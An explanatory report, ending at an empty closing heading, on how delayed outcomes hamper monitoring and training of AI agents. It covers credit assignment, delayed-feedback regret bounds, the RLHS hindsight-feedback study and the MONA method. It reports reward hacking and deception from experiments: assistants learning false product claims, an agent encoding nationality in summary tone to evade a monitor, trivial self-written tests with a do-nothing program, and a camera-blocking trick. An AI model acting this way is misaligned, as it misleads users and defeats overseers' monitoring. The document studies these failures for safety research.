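Nagaraj and Lee consider a trading agent that starts drifting towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. Their monitor needs about 35 observations to detect the problem with confidence. At ten observations a second, detection and response take 3.55 seconds, which leaves plenty of time. At one observation every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

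Even the second monitor might be able to detect a slower drift in time, so a longer effect delay would make this agent safer. The harm formula still works if $D$ ends at the first warning that someone can act on. A company that ranked actions by the date of the final outcome would overstate the danger of slow effects that give early warnings.

### Small changes that nobody understands

Christiano recognizes that low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause enormous trouble there if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing, because the situation could get worse one small step at a time without anyone grasping what the steps meant.

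A company's records might show a short delay for each of those steps, because someone saw each change on the day it happened. Strictly speaking, the consequence delay would not have ended, since nobody had connected the changes to the harm. More frequent checks wouldn't necessarily end it. Nagaraj and Lee describe monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record what the operations affect. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting parts of the main code base at the same rate, the count stays the same. Adding more of these monitors wouldn't help, but adding one that recorded which files were being deleted would.

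Buhl and colleagues use $Z$ for the smallest number of bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome. With one bad action a day and $Z = 100$, correction after 3 days would prevent that outcome, but correction after 120 days would be too late. Someone has to recognise the actions as bad first, though, and debates about individual answers may miss errors that are harmful only in combination. Their design therefore also resets the data centre after each run of, say, 12 hours, which makes it harder for errors to build up across runs even if nobody has noticed them.

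## What a late outcome does to a training signal

Loan defaults improve a lender's agent only to the extent that training uses them to update the model. This is difficult when the outcome arrives late. Training may have computed the reward before the outcome occurred, or it may give distant rewards little weight. Many other actions, and events unrelated to the agent, may have contributed to the outcome. The model that took the action may no longer be in use.

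### Effects after the end of the episode

REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of its kind, changes a model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

In this formula from Zhang's (2026) survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the whole episode. The larger the reward, the more the update raises the probability of the actions that preceded it.

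If a borrower defaults after the lending agent's episode ends, $R(\tau)$ does not include the default. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for a complete, well-argued file. On 3 March, it approves two borrowers with such files, one who will repay and another who will default in November. Both approvals receive a reward of 1, so training reinforces both.

Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* defines this cut-off by cause and effect. A consequence falls within the incentivized episode if it happens before the model is updated and the update responds to it. For example, an agent acts at time 1 and collects coins at time 5, and an update at time 6 depends on how many coins it got. A supervisor who predicted the coins perfectly could produce the same update at time 3. Carlsmith reserves the term "incentivized episode" for cases where the update responds to what actually happened, though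 he admits that it is tempting to treat the two cases alike.

Developers can misjudge where the cut-off lies. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers treat each day as a separate episode. Krueger and colleagues tried this with simple agents in 2020. Plain policy-gradient training, the family that includes REINFORCE, produced agents that took the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith thinks this happens because an agent that often gives points also often receives them from the day before, which raises the average reward recorded for giving. Effects in later episodes can therefore influence training even when the designers meant to exclude them, but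 a default that happens after the last update cannot.

A lender could extend the episode until the loan ends. But if training needed 1,000 successive updates, and each had to wait eight months for the results of the one before, it would take about 667 years. Running more loans in parallel would provide more data per update but wouldn't shorten the sequence. Longer episodes may also affect the model's goals. Carlsmith thinks that episode length, and whether people deliberately train for long-horizon tasks, affect the probability that a model acquires goals reaching beyond the episode. Such goals are a precondition for what he calls scheming, in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later.

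### Discounting

An outcome that does arrive within the episode may still count for very little. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, once for every step before the reward arrives. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, an agent with $H$ steps maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{k+1}$$

where $r_{k+1}$ is the reward that comes $k$ steps after the first one. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 5,000 steps away keeps $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7%, of its weight. A $2,000 loss would influence training about as much as an immediate loss of $13.

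The discount depends on the number of steps before the outcome, not the number of days. If each loan decision is a step and there are 500 a day, a default 120 days later is 60,000 steps away and keeps practically none of its weight. If each day is a step, the same default keeps 89% of its weight.

This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because developers can set $\gamma$ to 1. Zhang's formula for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method for training language models, has no discount. But an undiscounted reward also includes, at full weight, the effects of everything else that happened in those 5,000 steps.

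### Many actions, one outcome

Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to an outcome. GRPO hardly attempts it. The model tries the same task $G$ times, and every action in attempt $i$ receives the same credit,

$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j)$$

If four of eight attempts succeed, every action in a successful attempt gets +0.5 and every action in a failed one gets −0.5. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, and the dozens of correct actions that follow receive the same penalty as the mistake. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, an attempt takes from 20 to more than 100 turns.

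Over many attempts, the mistake becomes distinguishable from the correct actions, because those also appear in successful runs. If $T$ actions contribute equally and independently to the variation in the outcome, each accounts for $1/T$ of it, and the number of attempts needed to measure one action's effect grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Zhang similarly estimates that 100 turns make the signal about 100 times worse relative to the noise. He later adds that no single multiplier holds everywhere, because the variance also depends on how the actions relate to one another and on the baseline. There is experimental evidence of the problem, though not of the factor of 100. In a training framework called RAGEN, agents that received one reward per episode fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions.

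Researchers worked on this long before language-model agents. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a neural network to predict an episode's final return from the part seen so far. It then credits each step with the change in the prediction,

$$c_t = \hat{R}(s_{0:t}) - \hat{R}(s_{0:t-1})$$

where $s_{0:t}$ is the episode up to step $t$. If the predicted return rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when the agent finds a key, finding the key earns 0.2, and a step that leaves the prediction unchanged earns nothing. The paper compared this with two older methods on a simulated task with an adjustable delay. Monte Carlo learning averages the full returns that follow an action, while Q-learning passes reward back one step at a time. The table gives the average number of episodes that each method needed to learn the task.

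| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 steps | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 steps | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's training time barely grows with the delay. However, its network learns to predict returns from episodes whose returns are already known. A computer can simulate 35 steps in a moment, but with real loans, the lender would have to wait for the defaults before it could train the network.

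Later methods divide the return differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the observed return, and another that divides the return equally among the steps.

Zhang counts 56 new methods for language models between January 2024 and July 2026. One group looks back from the result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a successful run and asks how necessary each action was. The measure is how much more probable the action becomes once one knows that the run succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

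$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{P(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

Estimating the left side takes an extra pass through the language model. *GraphHCA* (2026) avoids this by using the right side, which requires only the chance of success before and after the action. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a signal that takes less compute, the improbability of the model's own response, to decide how far to score a step separately from the whole run. It reports that its method had the highest average success rates of those it compared on ALFWorld and WebShop, which simulate household chores and online shopping in tasks of 5 to 20 turns.

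More precise credit can reinforce a harmful step more strongly if the reward leaves out the step's late effect. Suppose the coding agent has a 40% chance of passing its tests, and opening the file store raises the chance to 60%. The ratio is 1.5, so this step gets extra credit even though it will lead to a theft in August. GRPO would have given it the same credit as every other step. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) observes that existing methods mainly redistribute a reward that comes from outside. They therefore can't add a penalty for the theft when that reward leaves it out.

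Even a complete reward may not show how much an action contributed to the outcome. Zhang proves that developers can estimate this contribution without bias if they restore the exact situation before the action, continue from there with that action and with an alternative, and compare the average results. Developers can do this for a coding agent in a sandbox, but a lender can't go back to the day it approved a loan and refuse it instead.

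Without such a comparison, the records may not show whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang proves this in the abstract, and the proof is easy to apply to lending. Suppose an agent offers half of its borrowers a payment plan, for a reason it doesn't record, and everybody repays. Perhaps the borrowers who got the plan would have defaulted without it. Or perhaps they would have repaid anyway, and the others would have defaulted if they had been offered it. The records are identical in both cases, although the plan is valuable in the first and harmful in the second.

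Credit assignment gets harder when more actions could have caused an outcome, so a longer delay doesn't always make it harder. A loan default can be traced by loan number to a single approval, even months later. Delay does make it harder when an agent keeps working on the same project. If a coding agent makes 40 changes a day to one program, a fault that appears within a day has about 40 possible causes, and one that appears after 90 days has about 3,600.

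### Other causes

The longer an outcome takes to arrive, the more unrelated events can affect it. A borrower who loses her job in September may default in November even if the decision to approve her loan was sound. Suppose the score for an outcome has a variance of 1 at the time of the action, and the variance grows by 0.1 each day. It is then 1.1 after one day and 10 after 90 days. The data needed to compare two versions of an agent grows in proportion to the variance. By the same kind of calculation as for the lender's rewritten instructions, detecting a difference of 0.5 in the score takes 69 outcomes from each version after one day and 627 after 90 days, about nine times as many.

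The calculation assumes that the action's effect stays the same size. If the effect had faded to half by day 90, the lender would need about 36 times as much data as on day 1. But some effects grow over time. There are no defaults to measure the day after an approval, so a one-day outcome has little noise but no information about defaults. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the signal grows faster than the noise.

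Ralph Clayton uses the term "agency horizon" for the delay after which an action's effect becomes statistically indistinguishable from background variation. In his simulations, noise that keeps growing produces such a horizon, but if the noise levels off, some information about the action can remain indefinitely. The simulations don't establish where the horizon lies for any real agent.

More data also can't remove noise that affects all the loans at once. In a recession, defaults rise throughout the portfolio, and a lender that compares this year's agent with last year's might attribute the rise to the agent. Randomly assigning applicants to the two versions during the same months largely solves this, since the recession affects both groups. The lender then has to plan the comparison before making the loans and keep using the weaker version while it waits for the results.

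Noise can also lead training to punish good decisions. Zhang notes that an action may look bad afterwards and still have been the best choice given what the agent knew, and that most current methods don't distinguish such actions from bad decisions. A lending agent penalised every time a borrower loses their job might learn to refuse people it should accept. The bad luck averages out over enough loans, but this takes more loans when the outcome is measured after 90 days than after one.

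### Results for a model already replaced

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, 60 days after Claude Opus 5. A lender that adopted each model on its release day, and had to wait 120 days for each loan's outcome, would learn the outcomes of Opus 5's first loans on 21 November. By then, Opus 5.5 would have been making the decisions for 60 days. If Anthropic kept up this pace, every outcome the lender received would be from a model at least two releases old.

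The same problem arises within training on a much shorter timescale. To keep their processors busy, developers often let the model generate new attempts while its parameters are changing, so the version that earned a reward may differ from the version that receives the update. A standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each old result by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

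If the old model approved a certain kind of file 90% of the time and the new model approves it 30% of the time, a default on such a file counts for a third as much as before.

Reweighting old results works reasonably well for single decisions and small changes, but in a long task the probability ratios between the new and old models multiply. If the new model is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 actions, the combined weight is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, and a single lucky run can dominate the update. And if the new model does something the old model never did, there is no old result to reweight.

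### The standard regret bounds

Mathematicians have studied learning with late feedback most thoroughly in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and sees the reward only for the option it picked. The learner's regret is how much more reward it would have collected by always choosing the single best option.

For rewards between 0 and 1 that follow a stable random pattern, Joulani and colleagues adapted a well-known algorithm, UCB1, which favours options that have done well or that it has seldom tried. Its expected regret after $n$ decisions is at most

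$$\sum_{i}\left(\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta_i} + 3.5\,\Delta_i + G_i\,\Delta_i\right)$$

The sum runs over every option worse than the best one. $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is on average, and $G_i$ is the largest number of its outcomes we can expect to be missing at once. The first two terms are present even when learning without delay, and the delay adds the last.

Suppose the lender is choosing between two sets of instructions. Borrowers repay 96% of the time under one and 86% under the other, so $\Delta = 0.1$ for the worse set. Over a year of 182,500 loans, the first two terms come to about 970 extra defaults. With up to 60,000 outstanding actions, the last term adds up to 6,000 more. The delay therefore accounts for most of the bound after one year, but the term it contributes is still 6,000 after ten years.

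Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, treat the harsher case in which rewards may shift in any way at all. With a fixed delay of $d$ decisions and $T$ decisions in total, the best regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of the order of

$$\sqrt{(d+K)\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Running $d+1$ copies of an algorithm in rotation, as in the older method, gives $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$. Because the delay now adds to the number of options instead of multiplying it, a short delay is nearly free. A lender choosing among ten sets of instructions could wait for ten further loans, about half an hour's business, at the cost of a bound only 1.4 times as high. With a delay of 60,000 loans the bound is 77 times as high as without one. Over a year it comes to about 105,000, more than half of all the loans the lender made.

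The algorithm achieves this by changing slowly. The proof by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues limits the learning rate so that the probability of choosing any option can grow by a factor of at most $1 + 1/d$ per decision, or about 2.7 over a delay of $d$ decisions. When results arrive, the learner therefore still behaves much like the one that produced them. The industry's 60-day replacement of whole models instead changes the learner abruptly.

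*Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) compares the harsh and stable cases for another common algorithm. With a delay of $\tau$, regret grows like $\sqrt{\tau T}$ if outcomes shift in the worst way and like $\sqrt{T} + \tau$ if they are random and stable. For the lender over ten years, these come to about 331,000 and 61,000.

A real lender has a harder problem than even the unfavourable formula suggests. In both papers, each reward eventually reaches the learner together with the decision that earned it. In practice, someone has to search for that decision, which adds to the detection delay, and many searches fail or never start.

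Joulani and colleagues also assume, for the stable case, that the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Loans violate this assumption. A borrower can default on a one-year loan in month four, but nobody knows that the loan has gone well until month twelve, so the first outcomes to arrive are all bad. An agent that learned from outcomes as they arrived would conclude that nobody repays. A coding agent is likely to develop the opposite bias, because a passing test shows up at once while a security hole may stay hidden.

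A bandit also chooses from a fixed list, its choices don't change the problem it faces next, and no single choice can add more than 1 to its loss. A language-model agent can write almost any command, its changes to a program become the starting point for its later work, and one command can delete a database. The bounds are better read as the minimum loss from delay in favourable conditions than as a forecast for a deployed agent.

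### Late labels and the next model

A late outcome can still train a later model. If the lender records which of Opus 5's borrowers defaulted, it can use the records to adjust whatever model it runs in 2027. Much of the information in a default is about the borrower and would be useful to any model. The lender could ignore which model made the decision and train a new one to predict default from the contents of the file, which removes the cut-off and most of the staleness problem. This largely works where the same kinds of cases recur, the records are good and the world changes slowly.

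Old records are less useful for finding faults that are specific to a new model. Suppose a new version starts accepting a type of forged payslip that its predecessor always rejected. The old records contain no loans granted on such payslips, so the lender can't use them to learn that those loans go bad. It has to wait another 120 days for the first evidence, and if it releases a new model every 60 days, it may never finish learning about one model's faults before the next arrives. Late labels also depend on earlier models' decisions, because the lender learns whether approved borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have.

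Someone then has to use the outcome in training. The lender has the repayment records, but the model's developer controls the parameters, so a default changes the model only if the lender shares the data or can retrain the model. For open-ended work, there may be no label to share. Zhang points out that the reward for a personal assistant or a research agent may be uncertain, subjective or "delayed indefinitely", and considers credit assignment under such rewards largely unsolved.

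Even when an agent can learn from late labels, they arrive too late to change decisions on the loans that produced them. If retraining and testing take another 60 days after the default, the outcome of a loan approved on 3 March doesn't affect the lender's agent until 30 August. At 500 loans a day, the agent will have made 90,000 further decisions without that information.

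## Rewarding a judgement now or an outcome later

A lender that can't wait 120 days for repayment records can have someone rate each approval on the day the agent makes it. This is called foresight feedback, because the rater doesn't know the outcome yet and has to predict it. Hindsight feedback comes from a rater who has seen the outcome or a simulation of it. In January 2025, two research groups proposed opposite changes to how developers reward agents. A group led from Princeton shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge. A group at Google DeepMind rewards each step for how useful an overseer expects it to be, without letting the outcome affect that judgement.

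### How an immediate rating rewards false hopes

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and can afford only the cheapest of three. The shop's AI assistant has no information about that model's resolution, and the real chance that it is 8K is 30%. Buying a suitable television scores 1, buying an unsuitable one scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0.

If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the customer puts the chance that the television will suit her at 30%. Buying it would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so she buys nothing. If the assistant claims that the television is 8K, she might put the chance at 95%. She then expects buying it to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average, so she buys it, although the television is no more likely to suit her.

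| Assistant's reply | What she does | What she expects when she rates the reply | What she gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it doesn't know | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Claims the television is 8K | Buys it | 0.9 | −0.4 |

If her rating reflects what she expects, the false claim gets the higher reward, and training makes such claims more common. If she rates the assistant after unpacking the television, the honest reply does better on average. Training on immediate ratings favors false claims even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, as long as some of its replies are more optimistic than others and raters can't check them on the spot. A customer who knew that the assistant always claimed 8K would ignore the claim, but she would have to learn that from earlier disappointments.

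Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the Princeton-led paper, write the two kinds of rating as

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as the television's features, $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and $U$ is the expected utility given both. In a foresight rating, $s$ comes from the person's own belief $b$, which the assistant's reply can change. In a hindsight rating, $s$ comes from a separate model of the world, $P_W$. The reply still affects what the person decides to buy, but not the product features used in the rating.

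A reviewer who scores the lending agent's files is in much the same position as the customer, because the agent chooses which facts about the borrower to stress. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern an agent can learn, every agent that meets the paper's standard of robust capability ends up reporting what the evaluator believes instead of what is true. It also proves that the risk remains even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as there are other situations in which the evaluator would make them.

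### The shopping experiment

In a 2026 paper in the proceedings of ACL, a conference on language processing, Liang and colleagues tested whether language models learn to raise false hopes and whether showing raters the result prevents this. They call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

Each scenario offers a customer three products from one of ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. Each product has a price and eight features, some of which the product information may omit. The assistant sees this information, but the customer has to ask for it. Two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as assistants. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase, and judged the service.

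The judge compared two consultations and picked the more satisfactory one. For foresight training it chose straight after the conversations, and for hindsight training it first learned the simulated outcome. In the main version, "partial hindsight", the judge received only limited information, closer to what a real buyer would find out. In "oracle hindsight" it received all the information. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation, and tested the results on 1,200 separate scenarios.

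They trained the assistants on these comparisons in two main ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) fits a reward model to the comparisons and then adjusts the assistant to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant to favour the preferred replies.

To measure true utility, the researchers gave −1 for a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for no purchase. A suitable product earned the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one earned 1. They also rescaled customer ratings from the usual five points to a range from −1 to 1. These are the averages for Llama-2-7B:

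| Training method | Feedback | Customer rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, since only unsuitable purchases score below zero. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell. PPO did significantly worse than DPO, as one would expect if PPO exploits the raters' errors more thoroughly. Hindsight training made utility positive, but 0.18 is only a little better than never buying anything.

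In two other simulated settings, restaurant recommendations and course advice, immediate feedback likewise raised satisfaction and lowered utility for Llama-3-8B, while hindsight feedback raised utility. Models trained only on shopping also showed some of the effect on general tests. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

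The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with Llama-3-8B assistants trained by DPO. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

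| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at ratings from the end of the chat would see almost no difference between the two assistants. Those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the assistant trained on immediate ratings, but they did for the other assistant.

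Who judges seems to matter little in this setting. In a further study, 30 people evaluated each of ten training scenarios. The majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer in all ten, and the simulated customer's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and the products were imaginary.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, examined what training on immediate ratings had changed inside the models. It controlled the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When that information didn't specify whether the product had the desired feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about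 the same products suggested that its own estimates hadn't worsened to the same extent. Training had mainly made its claims depend less on those estimates, so better product data alone probably wouldn't fix the problem.

### What the theorem covers

The theoretical result in *RLHS* concerns how far ahead a rater has to see. It assumes a rater who prefers one course of events to another with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$. $\Delta$ is the difference in total discounted reward, $\beta$ is how consistently the rater picks the better one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A rater who sees only the first $N$ steps after the interaction misjudges $\Delta$ by at most

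$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. This is the most that all the unseen steps can add up to. With a discount of 0.99 per day, the unseen part could make up 99% of the possible range for a rater who judges on the first day, about 30% after 120 days and 2.5% after a year. By looking far enough ahead, the rater can get as close as desired to a judgement based on the whole future.

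The theorem supports longer hindsight in general, but it doesn't show when a particular outcome becomes visible. For example, a borrower who defaults on day 250 looks like a success on day 120. The theorem also assumes that the observed outcomes are correct, so it can't justify the paper's more surprising claim that hindsight still helps when the AI system's own model simulates the outcome. That claim rests on a separate argument about independence and on an experiment.

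### Letting the model simulate its own outcomes

The simulator's judgement is independent of what the assistant tells the customer because the developer leaves their conversation out of the prompt when querying the simulator about the world. The assistant's reply may persuade a customer to buy the television, but it can't affect the simulator's judgement of whether the television is 8K. A poor simulator makes mistakes, but the assistant can't increase its reward by convincing the customer of them.

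However, errors that are independent of the reply can still make the wrong reply score higher. Suppose the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 40% instead of the true 30%. Buying then looks worth −0.2, and the honest reply still earns more than the false claim. If the simulator puts the chance at 70%, buying looks worth 0.4, and training rewards the false claim again. The simulator's estimates can be somewhat off, but they must be accurate enough to rank the replies correctly.

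Llama-2-7B met this condition in the shopping experiment. When it simulated the outcomes for its own PPO training, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. It therefore achieved about 93% of the larger simulator's improvement over immediate feedback. But shopping is a favourable case because it requires little forecasting. Whether a product meets a requirement depends mostly on a list of features that the assistant already has.

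Simulating a loan is harder. If a lending agent mistakes forged payslips for real ones, a simulator built from the same model may make the same mistake. The simulated borrower then repays, and the rater approves of the loan with false confidence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complicated causes over a long period. Their independence argument also depends on the simulator staying fixed. If training changed both the simulator and the assistant, it could reward more optimistic simulations.

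In one of the paper's examples, an assistant trained with partial hindsight still misleads a customer who wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs \$950, and Option B has them and costs \$770. The assistant mentions only Option A and says that nothing else fits. The customer buys it and gets the racks, so partial hindsight reveals nothing wrong. She would need to see the other products to know that she overpaid by \$180. Showing raters an outcome removes the reward for lying about that outcome, but the assistant can still exploit whatever the raters can't see.

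### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry about this possibility in *MONA*, the Google DeepMind paper. They study reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The false claim about the television is a single-step case, because a single reply earns the reward. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two actions, none of which would earn the reward alone. For example, an agent might first weaken the test that will grade its work and then submit poor work that passes.

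The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that come later in the episode. MONA adjusts the action at step $t$ to increase only

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A_t$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base the approval on what the agent's action actually led to.

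The agent runs through the task as usual. The training software then splits the run into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and updates the model as though each step were a complete episode. Each update therefore ignores later rewards, but the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer approves of the steps in them. In coding work, the overseer might approve of a useful test because it will help later, and the agent need not receive any reward for the program that eventually passes it.

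Under MONA, when the coding agent opens a file store to get a test to run, the reward for that step depends only on the overseer's judgement of it, and no longer on whether the tests later pass. An overseer who sees no good reason to open the store can withhold approval without foreseeing the theft in August. But if opening it looks like a sensible way to get the test running, the agent is still rewarded for it.

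MONA is stricter than what researchers usually call process-based supervision, which rewards how an agent works instead of, or as well as, its result. Developers can reward each step and still credit earlier steps for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent then learns a process that both looks good and sets up a high score at the end. Developers therefore have to choose both what to base the reward on and how far back to assign credit for it.

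| | Reward rests on a judgement of each step | Reward depends on what happened later |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit stays with the step** | MONA | A single reply rated in hindsight, as in RLHS |
| **Credit reaches earlier steps** | Process supervision with ordinary reinforcement learning | Outcome-based training |

### MONA's three tests

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards, so any difference in results comes from how far back each reward is credited to earlier actions.

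In one experiment, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrites a \$5,000 loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built a bias into the decisions that count as correct, so that nationality predicts the right answer every time, while whether income exceeds expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

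The ordinary agent exceeded this limit while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe Welsh applicants favourably and otherwise identical English applicants with suspicion, and then to read the tone of its own summary. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as a fair agent could, and the swap did not affect its score.

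In one experiment, the researchers reversed the monitor's sign by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent still hid the information in the tone, which suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agent to hide it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

In another experiment, the agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and for a program that passed them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality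 tests.

The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with another box, it can push in both and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the originally released data to confirm the difference between ordinary training and MONA. Ordinary training with a neural network led to the trick in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With perfect approval, MONA's figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath checked the reported numbers but did not independently repeat the training at full scale.

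Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to vary the optimisation horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent was optimised for. A longer horizon made the agent more capable and also more likely to find the trick. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but with the right horizon it did good work without the trick even when the approval was very noisy. The two experiments with language models have only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about tasks with a hundred steps.

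### The price of approval

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a strategy that works for reasons its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have rewarded it, because no human overseer would have approved of it at the time.

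The size of this loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the true future value of each action under that policy. If the approval reflects how well a given expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation, and performance is judged by the measured reward, which may be faulty. For current systems, the researchers recommend trying better monitoring and fixes to the reward before using MONA, which they developed for future systems whose tricks people might not be able to detect.

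Giving the overseer more information about results, in order to improve its judgement, can undo the protection. In the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary. The score for that decision became the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality. The update still covered only one step, but the reward for that step now included the outcome.

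Heath tried a learned overseer, made of simple classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to lead to intended or hacked behaviour. The best version produced no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. The runs were between 768 and 3,072 steps long, compared with roughly a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The pilot therefore leaves open whether learned approval is safe or just too weak for the agent to learn from.

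MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. An agent still gains by impressing the overseer at each step, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting it explain its actions can make this more likely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that adjust their behaviour to features of the evaluation, such as the signals that seem to matter to the evaluator. Monitoring the agent's reasoning as well as its actions may not prevent this. According to *Proof-of-Use* (2025), rewards for intermediate reasoning give denser feedback and may be harder to game, but they also give a model an incentive to obscure that reasoning. MONA's steps must also be small enough that no single one can do unacceptable harm.

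### Choosing between them

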